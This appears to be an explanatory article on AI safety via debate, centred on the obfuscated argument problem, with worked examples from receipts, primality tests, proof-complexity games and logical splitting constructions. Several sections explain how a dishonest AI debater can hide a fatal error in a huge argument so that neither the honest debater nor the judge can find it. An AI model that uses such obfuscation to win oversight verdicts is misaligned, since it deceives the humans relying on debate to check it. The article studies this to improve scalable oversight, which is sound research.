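# Knowing That an Argument Is False Versus Finding Its False Step in Debate

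## Debate, argument trees and what counts as a flaw

Debate is a proposed method for training and checking AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model trained to imitate one, decides who wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, introduced the method. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods that use limited human judgement to supervise work too long or too difficult for a person to inspect in full. It relies on the side with the correct answer being able to show where its opponent's argument goes wrong. Much of the theory since 2018 concerns cases where that side knows the argument is wrong but cannot find the error.

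### The game

Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to some limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. In the running example that Irving and colleagues use, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bali until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left that it thinks would change the judge's mind, without anyone listing every consideration for and against the two places.

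The verdicts are used to train a model, which plays many debates against a copy of itself and is reinforced for whatever wins. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, though they treat whether this is true in a given setting as an empirical question. If it is, a model trained to win should move towards honest answers. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that a single transcript proves little. A win is evidence for an answer only if the loser was good enough to raise the criticisms that mattered.

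Debates of this kind narrow to smaller and smaller claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one about a large software change. The critic says that a particular function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The code's author defends the function by tracing through it. The critic then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library, saying that the library behaves differently. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the live system runs a different version from the documented one. The judge can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

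In the debate literature, the honest debater defends the correct answer and the dishonest debater defends an incorrect one. The labels describe these positions, so a dishonest debater need not intend to deceive anyone.

### A small argument and its flaw

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a kitchen holds everything a pancake recipe calls for. The recipe lists flour, sugar, eggs and milk, and the kitchen has no milk. The debater splits the claim in two and then splits each half again:

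- The kitchen holds everything on the list.
  - The cupboard holds the dry ingredients.
    - There is flour.
    - There is sugar.
  - The fridge holds the cold ingredients.
    - There are eggs.
    - There is milk.

This is an argument tree. The claim at the top rests on two subclaims, smaller claims offered to support it, and each of those rests on two more. The four statements at the bottom are leaves, which the judge can check without further argument, here by opening a door and looking.

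A tree also needs an aggregation rule, which computes the truth of a claim from the truth of its subclaims. In the kitchen example, the rule is that all the subclaims must be true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a different rule, in which a statistical assumption counts as justified if a majority of the published papers in a field support it. Under that rule one bad paper usually doesn't change the result, whereas one missing ingredient makes the claim about the pancakes false. In the paper's formal version, everyone agrees on the rule before the debate begins, and the rule must return the right answer for a claim whenever it receives the right answers for the subclaims.

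A flaw in an argument for a false conclusion is a subclaim or leaf whose stated answer is wrong. In the kitchen tree, the dishonest debater has answered "true" to every line, and the lines about milk and the fridge, both below the top, are flaws. There is a reason they sit one above the other. If the stated answer at the top is wrong, at least one of the answers directly below it must also be wrong, because the aggregation rule produces a correct answer when all the answers below are correct. The same reasoning applies to that wrong subclaim and to each one under it, down to a leaf. An argument for a false conclusion therefore has at least one false leaf, connected to the top by an unbroken line of wrong answers, but knowing this isn't enough to locate the line.

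An argument can also fail because of a bad inference. If the recipe also needed baking powder, all four leaves could be true and the conclusion still false. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on their tests of debate with human participants, Barnes and Christiano count this as a flaw too. They call an argument tree flawed if some claim does not follow from the claims beneath it, or if an answer at the bottom is plainly worse than the alternative. They dealt with bad inferences by letting debaters contest whether the other answers support the conclusion, as one more question in the round. Li and colleagues get a similar effect by making a debater lose at once for proposing a split that the agreed rule rejects. Either way, a faulty inference becomes something to dispute like any other step, so it does little harm to think of flaws simply as wrong answers in the tree.

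Now suppose the honest debater says "milk". That word is a witness, a piece of information that lets anyone check a claim quickly. Here the claim is that the argument contains a flaw, and the judge can check it with one look in the fridge. The opposite claim, that the kitchen holds everything, has no witness this short. To confirm it without a debater's help, the judge has to look for all four ingredients.

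### Yes-or-no questions and searches

Computer scientists distinguish decision problems from search problems. The answer to a decision problem is yes or no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes such a problem as a set in which one wants to decide membership, so testing whether a number is prime means deciding whether it belongs to the set of primes. The answer to a search problem is an object that meets some condition. "Is anything missing from the kitchen?" is a decision problem, and "What is missing?" is a search problem. A flatmate who writes "you can't make pancakes, we're out of something" has answered only the first question.

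Knowing that an argument is false may not help a debater find its false step, though textbooks often treat the difference as minor. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines its problems as yes-or-no questions and remarks that classical reductions extend the treatment to searches. The usual method is to ask whether the left half of the tree contains a false leaf, then ask the same about the left half of whichever half contains one, and so on. Twenty answers are enough to pick out one leaf among a million. But each answer requires settling a new question, and a debater who knows that the top claim is false may have no idea how to answer any of them.

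Whether a search is feasible depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most some fixed power of that length in steps, such as n² or n³ for an input of length n. Theorists use this as their rough standard for "efficient". For an input of length 100, n³ is a million steps, which a laptop finishes in an instant. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰ on the same input, which is too many for any computer to finish.

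Human judgement has no known formula, so the theory represents it as an oracle, a black box that answers one simple yes-or-no question in a single step. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this with a review of studies on caffeine and learning, where the instructions exclude any study with clear methodological flaws. A person has to judge whether a flaw is clear, so each study requires a query to the oracle. The debaters can also query the oracle, but their queries represent a trained model's predictions of what a person would answer, so only the judge's queries take human time.

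### Trees too large to write out

A judge can check four leaves without a debate, so the case for debate rests on much larger trees. If every claim splits into q subclaims for d levels, the tree has qᵈ leaves, so ten subclaims at each of ten levels makes ten billion leaves. A debate builds only the part of the tree it visits. At each level, one debater splits a claim and the other chooses a subclaim to dispute. In this example, they reach a leaf after ten choices, and the judge can check it with one query.

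Barnes described this to Filan as one debater holding a tree in its head while the other walks down it looking for a leaf with a flaw. If a capable opponent who is trying hard to win ends at a leaf that turns out to be true, the judge has some reason to trust all the leaves that nobody looked at. The hope was that debate would let a person rely on an argument that no person could read, because the opponent would expose any false leaf.

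Irving and colleagues supported this hope with a theorem. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and asked what a debate could settle as it gets longer. With no debaters, the judge can answer only the questions it can work out for itself, which form the class P. A single debater can give the judge a witness to check, which extends the range to NP, the questions whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable witnesses. With a second debater who replies, the question becomes whether there is an opening statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, all the questions a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The proof takes only a couple of lines because a textbook theorem already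 puts every PSPACE question into this alternating form. This large class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, as well as simulating a process for exponentially many steps.

Their example is counting the primes below 2ⁿ, where the judge can test any single number but not all of them. The first debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the second debater names that half. The first debater then splits that half, and they repeat this until the dispute concerns one number, which the judge tests. For n = 100, this takes about a hundred rounds instead of 10³⁰ separate tests.

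Only the second debater's move is difficult. To name the half with the wrong count, the debater has to know the right count, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly the square root of 2ⁿ steps, or about 10¹⁵ when n is 100. This doesn't affect the theorem, which allows both debaters unlimited computing power and restricts only the judge. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

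A later result shows how much depends on this assumption. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. In one of its protocols, the first debater writes out the result of every elementary logical step in a computation, and the second debater gives the address of a wrong step. The judge reads the address and three more bits, which are the step's output and its two inputs. For a computation of a million steps, this comes to about 23 bits, 20 of which are the address. The judge has so little to read because the second debater has already found the error. The model again treats the debaters as all-powerful, so it doesn't count the work of finding that error.

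Li and colleagues point out that the 2018 result requires the second debater to determine which of its opponent's subproblems is flawed, and that doing so may take far more computation than writing the subproblems down. They call this a serious obstacle for any debater with bounded computing power. Barnes, speaking to Filan, called the assumption of unbounded debaters totally unreasonable.

Nobody working on debate had expected to build such debaters. Barnes and Christiano write that they had hoped for something weaker. They thought a trained model might have clever internal representations that let it solve problems whose human-readable arguments are exponentially long, and that debate would let it unpack only the disputed part. By 2020 they considered this too optimistic. In debates between people about physics problems, they found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with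 a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes later told Filan that they had not robustly shown this by experiment, though she was pessimistic about it.

They named this difficulty the obfuscated argument problem. An obfuscated argument has only a few wrong steps and is so large that no one is likely to find one by searching. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaws are. When the judge asks which step is wrong, the honest debater can say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

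## When a false step is easy to find

Many false arguments aren't obfuscated. The honest debater knows that the argument contains a flaw and can easily find it, because the debater can settle any subclaim or has a complete written copy of the argument, a proof of the opposite conclusion, or a counterexample.

### Halving the argument

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a company's 1,024 receipts add up to $90 more than they do. Its argument is a running total with one step for each receipt, and at receipt 700 the debater has entered $10 as $100. The honest debater has added up the receipts but hasn't yet seen its opponent's running totals, so it knows only that the final figure is wrong.

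It asks for the total after receipt 512. This figure matches its own, so it disputes the second half of the argument. The total after receipt 768 is $90 too high, which narrows the dispute to receipts 513 to 768. The next midpoints are 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699, after which only receipt 700 remains. Narrowing 1,024 (2¹⁰) receipts to one takes ten rounds. The judge looks only at receipt 700 and the totals just before and after it.

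The method works because the disputed stretch always starts from a correct total and ends at a wrong one. Whatever total the dishonest debater gives for the midpoint, the same will be true of one of the two halves. A false total at receipt 512, for example, would only move the error into the first half.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a general version that replaces the running total with the full state of a computation, including everything in its memory. A computation of T steps needs about log₂ T rounds. The honest debater's work stays proportional to T, because it can compare each claimed state with its own run of the same computation. The judge reads one state per round and checks a single step at the end, with at most one query to human judgement.

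The same search works on an argument tree. The honest debater follows the wrong answers down from the top and reaches a false leaf after d rounds in a tree with d levels. If every claim has ten subclaims, the debater has to judge at most nine at each level, because if nine are true the tenth must be false. A tree with ten billion leaves has ten levels, so ninety judgments are enough.

This assumes that the honest debater can tell whether each subclaim it meets is true. With the receipts this takes almost no work, because adding them up once gives every running total. In other arguments, some subclaims are harder to settle than the original question, so the honest debater may not know which half to dispute even in the first round.

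### Writing out every step

A debater can avoid deciding large subclaims if its opponent has to write out the whole argument in small steps. This is the main idea of doubly-efficient debate. The protocol applies to a computation that both debaters know how to carry out, such as following a set of written instructions. In its simplest version, it has three stages:

1. The first debater carries out the computation and writes a transcript with an entry for every step.
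2. The second debater names one entry that it says is wrong, and lists the earlier entries on which that one depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks whether the named one follows from the others, asking a person if the step calls for human judgement. The second debater wins if the entry is wrong, and the first debater wins if it is right.

If the transcript is false, the honest debater can find a flaw by rerunning the computation and looking for the first entry that differs. It has to be the first, because a later entry can be wrong even if its own step is correct. In the example with the receipts, every total from receipt 700 onwards is $90 too high, but the step at receipt 900 correctly adds that receipt to the previous total, so a debater who objected to entry 900 would lose.

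For a computation of T steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, where the extra factor of log T covers the overhead of simulating the machine. The number of queries to human judgement doesn't grow with T, so a person could help check a long legal contract by judging only a few sentences. This kind of debate is called "doubly-efficient" because it limits the honest debater's time as well as the judge's. In this version, the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because the dishonest side still has to write down a false transcript, which the honest side has time to read.

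A variant of debate covers problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The first debater proposes a solution, such as a research plan, and then writes out the steps that check it. The second debater only has to find an error in those steps and doesn't need to come up with a better plan.

People often disagree about a judgement, so another version uses probabilities. At each step, the first debater states how likely a person is to answer yes. The second debater estimates the same probability from its own model of human judgement and stops the debate at the first step where the stated figure is off by more than a set tolerance. The judge then asks a sample of people about that step. Scanning for such a flaw still takes time roughly proportional to T.

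The probabilistic version works only if small errors in the probabilities can't change the result much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K such that if no probability is off by more than ε, the chance of a final "yes" is off by less than Kε. The average of a yes-or-no poll meets this condition easily, but a test of whether the number of yes answers is odd or even doesn't, because changing one answer reverses the result. The honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and the number of human judgements grows with K². Even when K is 1, the constants in the proof require about 20 million samples of the disputed step, which is far from practical.

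Both versions need an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time, and that is practical for a debater to write out. This rules out many cases. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a model that learned quick ways to solve a problem during training. The model may need only a few steps, while an argument that a person could follow might be as long as the training data. A transcript that long is useless in practice, even if the time needed to scan it is only proportional to its length.

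The post describes a shortcut in which the first debater writes a short transcript in its own terms, the second disputes one step, and the first expands only that step into pieces that a person can check. If there are 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 pieces, the debaters write 2,000 entries instead of a million. But the second debater has to identify which of the 1,000 unexpanded steps is false, so it again needs to be able to decide whether subclaims are true.

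### Questioning someone who defends a falsehood

*How To Lie Without Being (Easily) Convicted* (Pudlák and Buss, 1995) studies how long proofs in propositional logic have to be, using a game in which the dishonest player gives no argument and only answers questions. That player claims to know an assignment of true or false to every variable that makes a certain formula false. The formula is a tautology, meaning it is true under every assignment, so the player is lying. The other player asks questions until the lie is exposed.

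*Lower Bounds for Bounded Depth Frege Proofs via Pudlák-Buss Games* (Ben-Sasson and Harsha, 2010) describes the game as a criminal trial. Sam is the liar and Pavel is the prosecutor. In each round Pavel names a formula, and Sam says whether it is true or false under his supposed assignment. The jury knows only the definitions of basic connectives such as "not" and "or". To convict Sam, Pavel must show an immediate contradiction, meaning a few answers that together violate one of these definitions.

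Suppose Sam denies that "the shop is open or the shop is not open". Pavel asks whether the shop is open. If Sam says yes, he contradicts his denial, because an "or" statement is true when either part is true. If he says no, Pavel asks whether "the shop is not open" is true. If Sam says yes to this, he again contradicts his denial, and if he says no, he contradicts the answer he has just given.

For a longer formula, Pavel could ask about every variable and every connective, but the number of questions would grow in proportion to the formula's length. He needs far fewer questions if he has a proof of the formula. Suppose the proof has S lines and ends with the formula itself. Pavel first asks whether all S lines are true. Sam has already denied the last line, so he has to say no. Pavel then asks whether the first half of the lines are all true, and keeps halving the range until Sam has said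 that the first i lines are all true but the first i + 1 are not, which in effect denies line i + 1.

That line is either an axiom or follows by a rule from a few earlier lines. Pavel asks about those lines, and Sam must either deny one he has already accepted or accept them all and deny what follows from them. Pavel needs a fixed number of further questions to bring out the contradiction. For a proof of a million lines, he needs about 20 questions to find the line and then a few more.

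Pavel never has to decide whether a subclaim is true, because he uses Sam's answers to choose which half to search. But he needs a proof of the opposite conclusion. A single question may also contain half the lines of the proof, so even a few rounds can take a lot of work.

Pudlák and Buss also proved a converse. If Pavel can always win within r rounds, the formula has a proof of size about 2ʳ. So the number of rounds he needs is proportional to the logarithm of the length of the shortest proof. If the formula has no reasonably short proof, Pavel cannot convict Sam quickly with any line of questioning.

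Ben-Sasson and Harsha apply this to a claim that anyone can see is false. Sam says he has put n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no two sharing a hole. Pavel may ask only about formulas with a fixed limit on how often the connectives alternate, which are poorly suited to counting. Sam starts with no arrangement in mind and commits to places for a few pigeons at a time, as the questions require. Since n pigeons fit into n holes, he can stay consistent for about n/k rounds if each answer places k pigeons. The length of the shortest proof of this restricted type is exponential in some fixed power of n. Pavel knows from the start that Sam is lying, but he can't show it quickly with the questions he is allowed.

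*Prover-Adversary games for systems over (non-deterministic) branching programs* (Das and Delkos, 2025) extends the game to questions about branching programs, which are flowcharts that test one variable at a time. The questioner again searches the proof for the first line that the liar denies, and the number of rounds still grows with the logarithm of the proof's size. The paper also uses halving in a simpler case. If someone says that a list of n statements isn't entirely true, the questioner asks whether each half is entirely true. The person can't say yes to both without contradicting themselves, so after about log n rounds they have to deny one particular statement.

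### Counterexamples and false clauses

Another search begins with a set of rules that can't all hold. Consider a work rota for three people:

- Ann or Ben works.
- If Ben works, Ann works.
- If Ann works, Cal works.
- If Ann works, Cal does not.

No rota satisfies all four rules, so every rota breaks at least one, and the task is to find a broken rule. Computer scientists call this false-clause search. A clause states that at least one of several variables or negated variables is true, and each of the four rules can be written as one. The second, for example, means "Ben doesn't work or Ann works". A formula is unsatisfiable if no assignment makes all its clauses true. In *Separations in Proof Complexity and TFNP*, Göös, Hollender and colleagues (2022) define the problem for an unsatisfiable formula with clauses C₁ to Cₘ. Given an assignment x, the task is to find a number i for which Cᵢ(x)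 = 0, meaning that x makes clause i false.

If someone has written out the clauses and the assignment, one pass through the clauses is enough to find a false one. The problem is harder when the assignment is very long and looking up each value takes effort. The searcher then follows a decision tree, a plan in which each answer determines the next question. For the rota, two questions are always enough. The searcher first asks whether Ann works. If she doesn't, the searcher asks about Ben, and the first rule fails if he is off, while the second fails if he is working. If Ann does work, the searcher asks about Cal, and the answer shows whether the third or the fourth rule fails.

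The same tree, read from the bottom up, is a proof that no valid rota exists. The first two rules together imply that Ann works, and the last two imply that she doesn't, which is a contradiction. Each inference combines a clause containing a variable with one containing its negation to produce a new clause without that variable. This method of proof is called resolution, and it is tree-like if each derived clause is used in only one later step. Every question in the decision tree corresponds to one inference in the proof.

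Göös and colleagues state the general result, which dates from the 1990s. Up to a constant factor, the number of values the best decision tree must look up equals the smallest possible sum of a tree-like resolution proof's depth and the logarithm of its size. A searcher can therefore find a false clause in a few questions exactly when there is a shallow proof that a false clause must exist.

Some formulas have no such proof. *Hardness measures and resolution lower bounds* (2013) describes a game, due to Pudlák and Impagliazzo, that can show this. A questioner asks for the values of variables, and an opponent called the Delayer either answers or lets the questioner choose. The Delayer scores a point each time the questioner chooses. If the Delayer can score p points against every questioner, every tree-like resolution proof has size at least 2ᵖ. Finding a false clause then takes at least p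 questions in the worst case.

False-clause search can also help find errors in a written proof. Suppose the rules for a different rota can all hold, but a dishonest debater has written a resolution proof that they can't. The honest debater has a rota that satisfies every rule, so the proof must be wrong, but it isn't obvious which step is wrong. *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (Fleming, Grosser and colleagues, 2026) studies a search problem of this form called WrongProof. The input is a formula, an assignment and a supposed proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. The task is to find either a clause that the assignment makes false or an error in the proof. At least one of these must exist, and a scan finds one in time polynomial in the length of the input.

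The honest debater can also work backwards from the end of the proof. The final contradiction is false under any rota. If the last inference is valid, at least one of the two lines it was drawn from must also be false under the debater's rota. The debater moves to that line and repeats the check. The debater's rota satisfies all the rules, so the search can't end at a false rule and must reach an invalid inference. Fleming and colleagues work backwards in the same way in one of their proofs.

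The counterexample makes this possible because the debater can fill in the values from the rota and tell whether each subclaim in the proof is true, just as the debater with the receipts could. A debater who has some other reason to think the conclusion false, but no counterexample, can't check the proof this way.

### What the judge reads and what the debaters compute

The judge can have little to do even when the honest debater needs an enormous search to find the false step. In their 2026 paper, *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure only the judge's work. They use debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read to reach the right verdict. In the protocol where the second debater gives the address of a wrong step, the judge reads that address and three more bits. The table compares this with the work of an honest debater who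 runs the computation to find the error.

| Steps in the computation | Bits the judge reads | Steps the honest debater runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 13 | about a thousand |
| 2²⁰ | 23 | about a million |
| 2⁴⁰ | 43 | about a trillion |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 103 | about 10³⁰ |

Doubling the length of the computation doubles the honest debater's work but gives the judge only one more bit to read. In the first two rows, the debate takes little work for anyone. In the last row, the judge could finish in minutes, but no debater could ever produce the transcript, let alone check it.

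The main theorem of the 2026 paper shows more generally that a little reading is enough for every problem that debate can settle with all-powerful debaters and a polynomial-time judge. For an input of n bits, the judge needs to read only a constant multiple of log n bits. In the proof, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate, whose transcript the judge would normally have to read and evaluate. One debater then writes out the judge's evaluation step by step, the other points to an error in it, and the judge checks only that step. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least log n bits, or about 20 for an input of a million bits.

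Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the human effort a debate requires grows with the logarithm of the input's length, however complex the problem is. That is true of the judge's reading, but the honest debater may have far more work to do, because the theorem covers computations that run for exponentially many steps in a modest amount of memory. Repeated halving narrows a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps to a single step in a hundred rounds. Unless the computation has a shortcut, though, the honest debater must run 2⁹⁹ steps to choose a half in the first round.

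Doubly-efficient debate excludes cases like this by requiring the honest debater to run in polynomial time. The 2026 paper lists as an open problem whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters have limited computing power.

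## Knowing that a conclusion is false without knowing which step fails

An honest debater can be certain that a conclusion is false and still be unable to settle any of the subclaims under it. For example, a computer can tell that a number isn't prime without finding how it factors.

### A search for a factor

Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime, and the dishonest debater says it is. A prime number has no factors except 1 and itself. If a number above 1 isn't prime, it has another factor no bigger than its square root, because two factors above the square root would multiply to more than the number. The square root of 8,051 is just under 90, so the dishonest debater only has to rule out the 88 numbers from 2 to 89. It splits them into eight intervals of eleven numbers and claims that no number from 2 to 12 divides 8,051, that none from 13 to 23 does, and so on up to 79 to 89.

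The aggregation rule requires all eight subclaims to be true. Seven are, but the last is false because 8,051 is 83 × 97, and 83 lies between 79 and 89.

The honest debater doesn't know these factors, but it can run a primality test. A theorem of Fermat's implies that if N is a prime greater than 2, then 2ᴺ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For 8,051 the debater needs the remainder of 2⁸⁰⁵⁰, a number with more than 2,400 digits. It never has to write that number out. It starts with 2 and repeatedly squares, sometimes doubling as well, and after each operation it keeps only the remainder on division by 8,051. Twelve squarings and eight doublings give a final remainder of 2,274. A prime would have given 1, so 8,051 isn't prime. (Some numbers that aren't prime also leave a remainder of 1, but a number that fails the test is certainly not prime.)

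None of those twenty operations tests a possible factor, and 2,274 does not single out any of the intervals. If the judge asks which of the eight subclaims is false, the honest debater can say only that each has about a one-in-eight chance of being false.

Halving the argument doesn't help here. The debater with the receipts could compare its opponent's midpoint total with its own, but now the midpoint question is whether any number from 2 to 45 divides 8,051, and the primality test doesn't settle that. If the debater could answer such questions, three answers would identify the interval and at most four more would identify 83. So a reliable way of choosing the half with the false step would also be a way of factoring the number.

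With a number this small, the debater can do all 88 divisions. It might also notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which gives the factors 90 − 7 and 90 + 7. Cryptographers use numbers for which no such shortcut is known. One example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. A laptop can run the Fermat test on it in a fraction of a second, since the test takes only about 2,000 squarings. But its square root is about 10³⁰⁸, so an argument that nothing up to the square root divides it has about 10³⁰⁸ leaves. A debate that halved the range in every round would get down to one number in about 1,024 rounds, and the judge could then do a single division, but the honest debater would have to choose the right half in every round.

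Nobody is known to have factored RSA-2048. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attempts, listed it as unbroken on 1 December 2026. The site estimated that it is 35 billion times harder to factor than the largest RSA number factored so far, which has 896 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher set that record in September with the help of the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors. In late November, a rumour spread that an AI company had cracked RSA-2048. *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's papers were about newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

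In 2020, Barnes and Christiano illustrated obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, using only one split. Their dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X and none greater than X. As written, this split doesn't quite work, because the honest debater can always name a false claim in the first round. RSA-2048 has one prime factor below its square root and one above it. If X is at or below the square root, the claim about greater factors is false, and if X is above it, the claim about smaller factors is false. Limiting both claims to numbers up to the square root, as in the example with 8,051, fixes this because only one factor is then in range.

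The honest debater may have some idea where that factor is. The two primes behind an RSA number are usually about the same length, so the smaller one should be near the top of the range, and the debater could guess correctly which half contains it at the first split. Barnes and Christiano address this by having the dishonest debater choose X so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is equally likely to be on either side of X.

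### Splitting any false claim

The factoring argument needs a special kind of number, but Barnes and Christiano also give a construction from propositional logic that can start from any false claim.

Call the claim X. The dishonest debater picks another proposition, B, that seems about 50% likely to be true. It then replaces X with two subclaims:

- B ⇒ X
- (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X

The arrow means "if … then", and logicians count such a statement as false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. Anyone who accepts both subclaims has to accept X, so the split is valid. The table gives the truth values of the two subclaims in every case.

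| X | B | B ⇒ X | (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | **false** | true |
| false | false | true | **false** |

If X is true, both subclaims are true because their conclusions are true. If X is false, both conclusions are false, so each subclaim is false exactly when its premise is true. The premise of B ⇒ X is B, and the premise of the other subclaim is B ⇒ X, which is true exactly when B is false. So when X is false, exactly one subclaim is false, and whether B is true determines which one.

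B can be unrelated to X. For example, X could be "8,051 is prime" and B could be "the coin in that drawer shows heads". The dishonest debater claims first that if the coin shows heads, then 8,051 is prime, and second that if the first claim is true, then 8,051 is prime. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these claims is false but would have to open the drawer to find out which.

The dishonest debater can split each subclaim again in the same way. A true subclaim splits into two true parts, and a false one splits into one true part and one false part, so exactly one leaf is false however many times the debater repeats this. After ten levels, one of the 1,024 leaves is false.

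Suppose the debater uses a single proposition for all the splits on a level, with B₁ for the top level, B₂ for the next, and so on. The truth values of these propositions determine which leaf is false. One finds it by starting at the top and taking the left-hand part whenever the level's proposition is true and the right-hand part whenever it is false. With three levels, if B₁ is true, B₂ false and B₃ true, the route is left, right, left, which leads to the third of the eight leaves. With ten levels, finding the false leaf requires ten truth values. If nobody knows whether any of the propositions is true, and each is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the others, each leaf has a 1-in-1,024 chance of being the false one.

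The 2020 post first splits a false claim F into A and A ⇒ F, where A is about 50% likely to be true, and uses the construction above from the next level down. As before, exactly one of the two subclaims is false. But if the same split is used on a true claim and A happens to be false, the argument contains a false step even though its conclusion is correct. Starting with B ⇒ X avoids this, so an argument of this form for a true claim never contains a flaw.

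The logic alone explains how a dishonest debater can spread one error thinly over many leaves, but it doesn't make the leaves easier to judge. Every leaf contains X, and a leaf can be false only if X is false. A judge who could see unaided that a leaf was false would therefore already know that X was false and wouldn't need a debate.

Barnes and Christiano's method for ordinary language avoids this by introducing new subject matter at every split. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must resemble one an honest debater would make and be substantial enough that someone who wrongly assumed it could use it to support the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then splits each of those two claims in the same way. After many splits, either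 the claim under dispute is true, or the debater has accumulated enough false assumptions to defend a false claim easily.

They report that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and they published trees for problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early splits in these trees, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. A reader pointed out that the honest debater's probabilities in the ball problem matched those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false and spread the doubt equally over the parts. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and Barnes replied that the researchers hadn't tested this systematically.

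### When the debaters' model doesn't know

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* formally models the difficulty by adding a second oracle to the one for human judgement. This debater oracle represents what the trained model can answer, including by shortcuts it learned in training that no person could follow. Both oracles can now return "don't know" as well as yes or no. The debater oracle can answer every question the human oracle can, and some others. The formal model also assumes that any one answer from the debater oracle can be expanded, with extra work, into steps that a person can judge.

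The shortcut from the same post is meant to take advantage of this by having the debaters expand only the disputed step. With three levels of 1,000 steps, they write 3,000 entries instead of a billion. In general, k levels of t steps require about kt entries instead of tᵏ, so the shortcut saves more as levels are added.

Now suppose the first debater is dishonest. It writes a transcript of 1,000 queries to the debater oracle that the oracle would answer with "don't know", but it records a yes or a no for each, and exactly one is wrong. The oracle may still be able to answer the original question, so both debaters can know that the conclusion is false. But to be sure of finding the wrong entry, the honest debater has to expand all 1,000 queries. If each expands into 1,000 human steps, that takes a million steps, so the shortcut saves no steps.

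In the factoring example, the debater oracle can determine whether RSA-2048 is prime, because the test is quick, but it returns "don't know" when asked whether a large interval contains a factor. Repeated halving needs a yes or a no at every midpoint, so it fails in the first round. The questions get easier as the intervals shrink, but it would take more than 900 halvings to reach an interval of a few billion numbers, which a computer could search directly.

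A commenter on the post asked how often this happens. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater has to spread the probability of error over many leaves. That is easy with prime numbers, but the commenter thought it might often be hard, and that people might be able to tell when it was. The reply distinguished factoring from a weaker and probably more common case. When the task is to find the best of something, a debater can offer its best answer so far while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. An honest critic with more computing power can then win, so one could test the answer by giving each side extra resources in turn and seeing whether the verdict changes. With factoring, a debater either has the factor or has no idea what it is, so a moderate amount of extra work doesn't help the critic.

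### Giving probabilities instead of a step

Even without a witness, the honest debater can say how likely each step is to be wrong, but it has to do so carefully. In the argument about 8,051, suppose it says that each of the eight subclaims has a 7/8 chance of being true. A judge who treats the subclaims as independent will multiply the probabilities and conclude that 8,051 has a 34% chance of being prime, although the debater is certain that it isn't.

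Conditional probabilities fix this. The debater gives the first subclaim a 7/8 chance. If the first interval doesn't contain the factor, seven intervals remain, so the second subclaim gets 6/7, the next gets 5/6, and so on. If the first seven intervals are all empty, the factor must be in the eighth, so the last subclaim gets 0, which makes the product 0, as it should be. Barnes and Christiano made this a rule of their debates. Both debaters answer each question assuming that the debater who wrote the questions answered the earlier ones correctly. In their example with two claims, the honest debater gives the first a 50% chance and the second no chance if the first is true.

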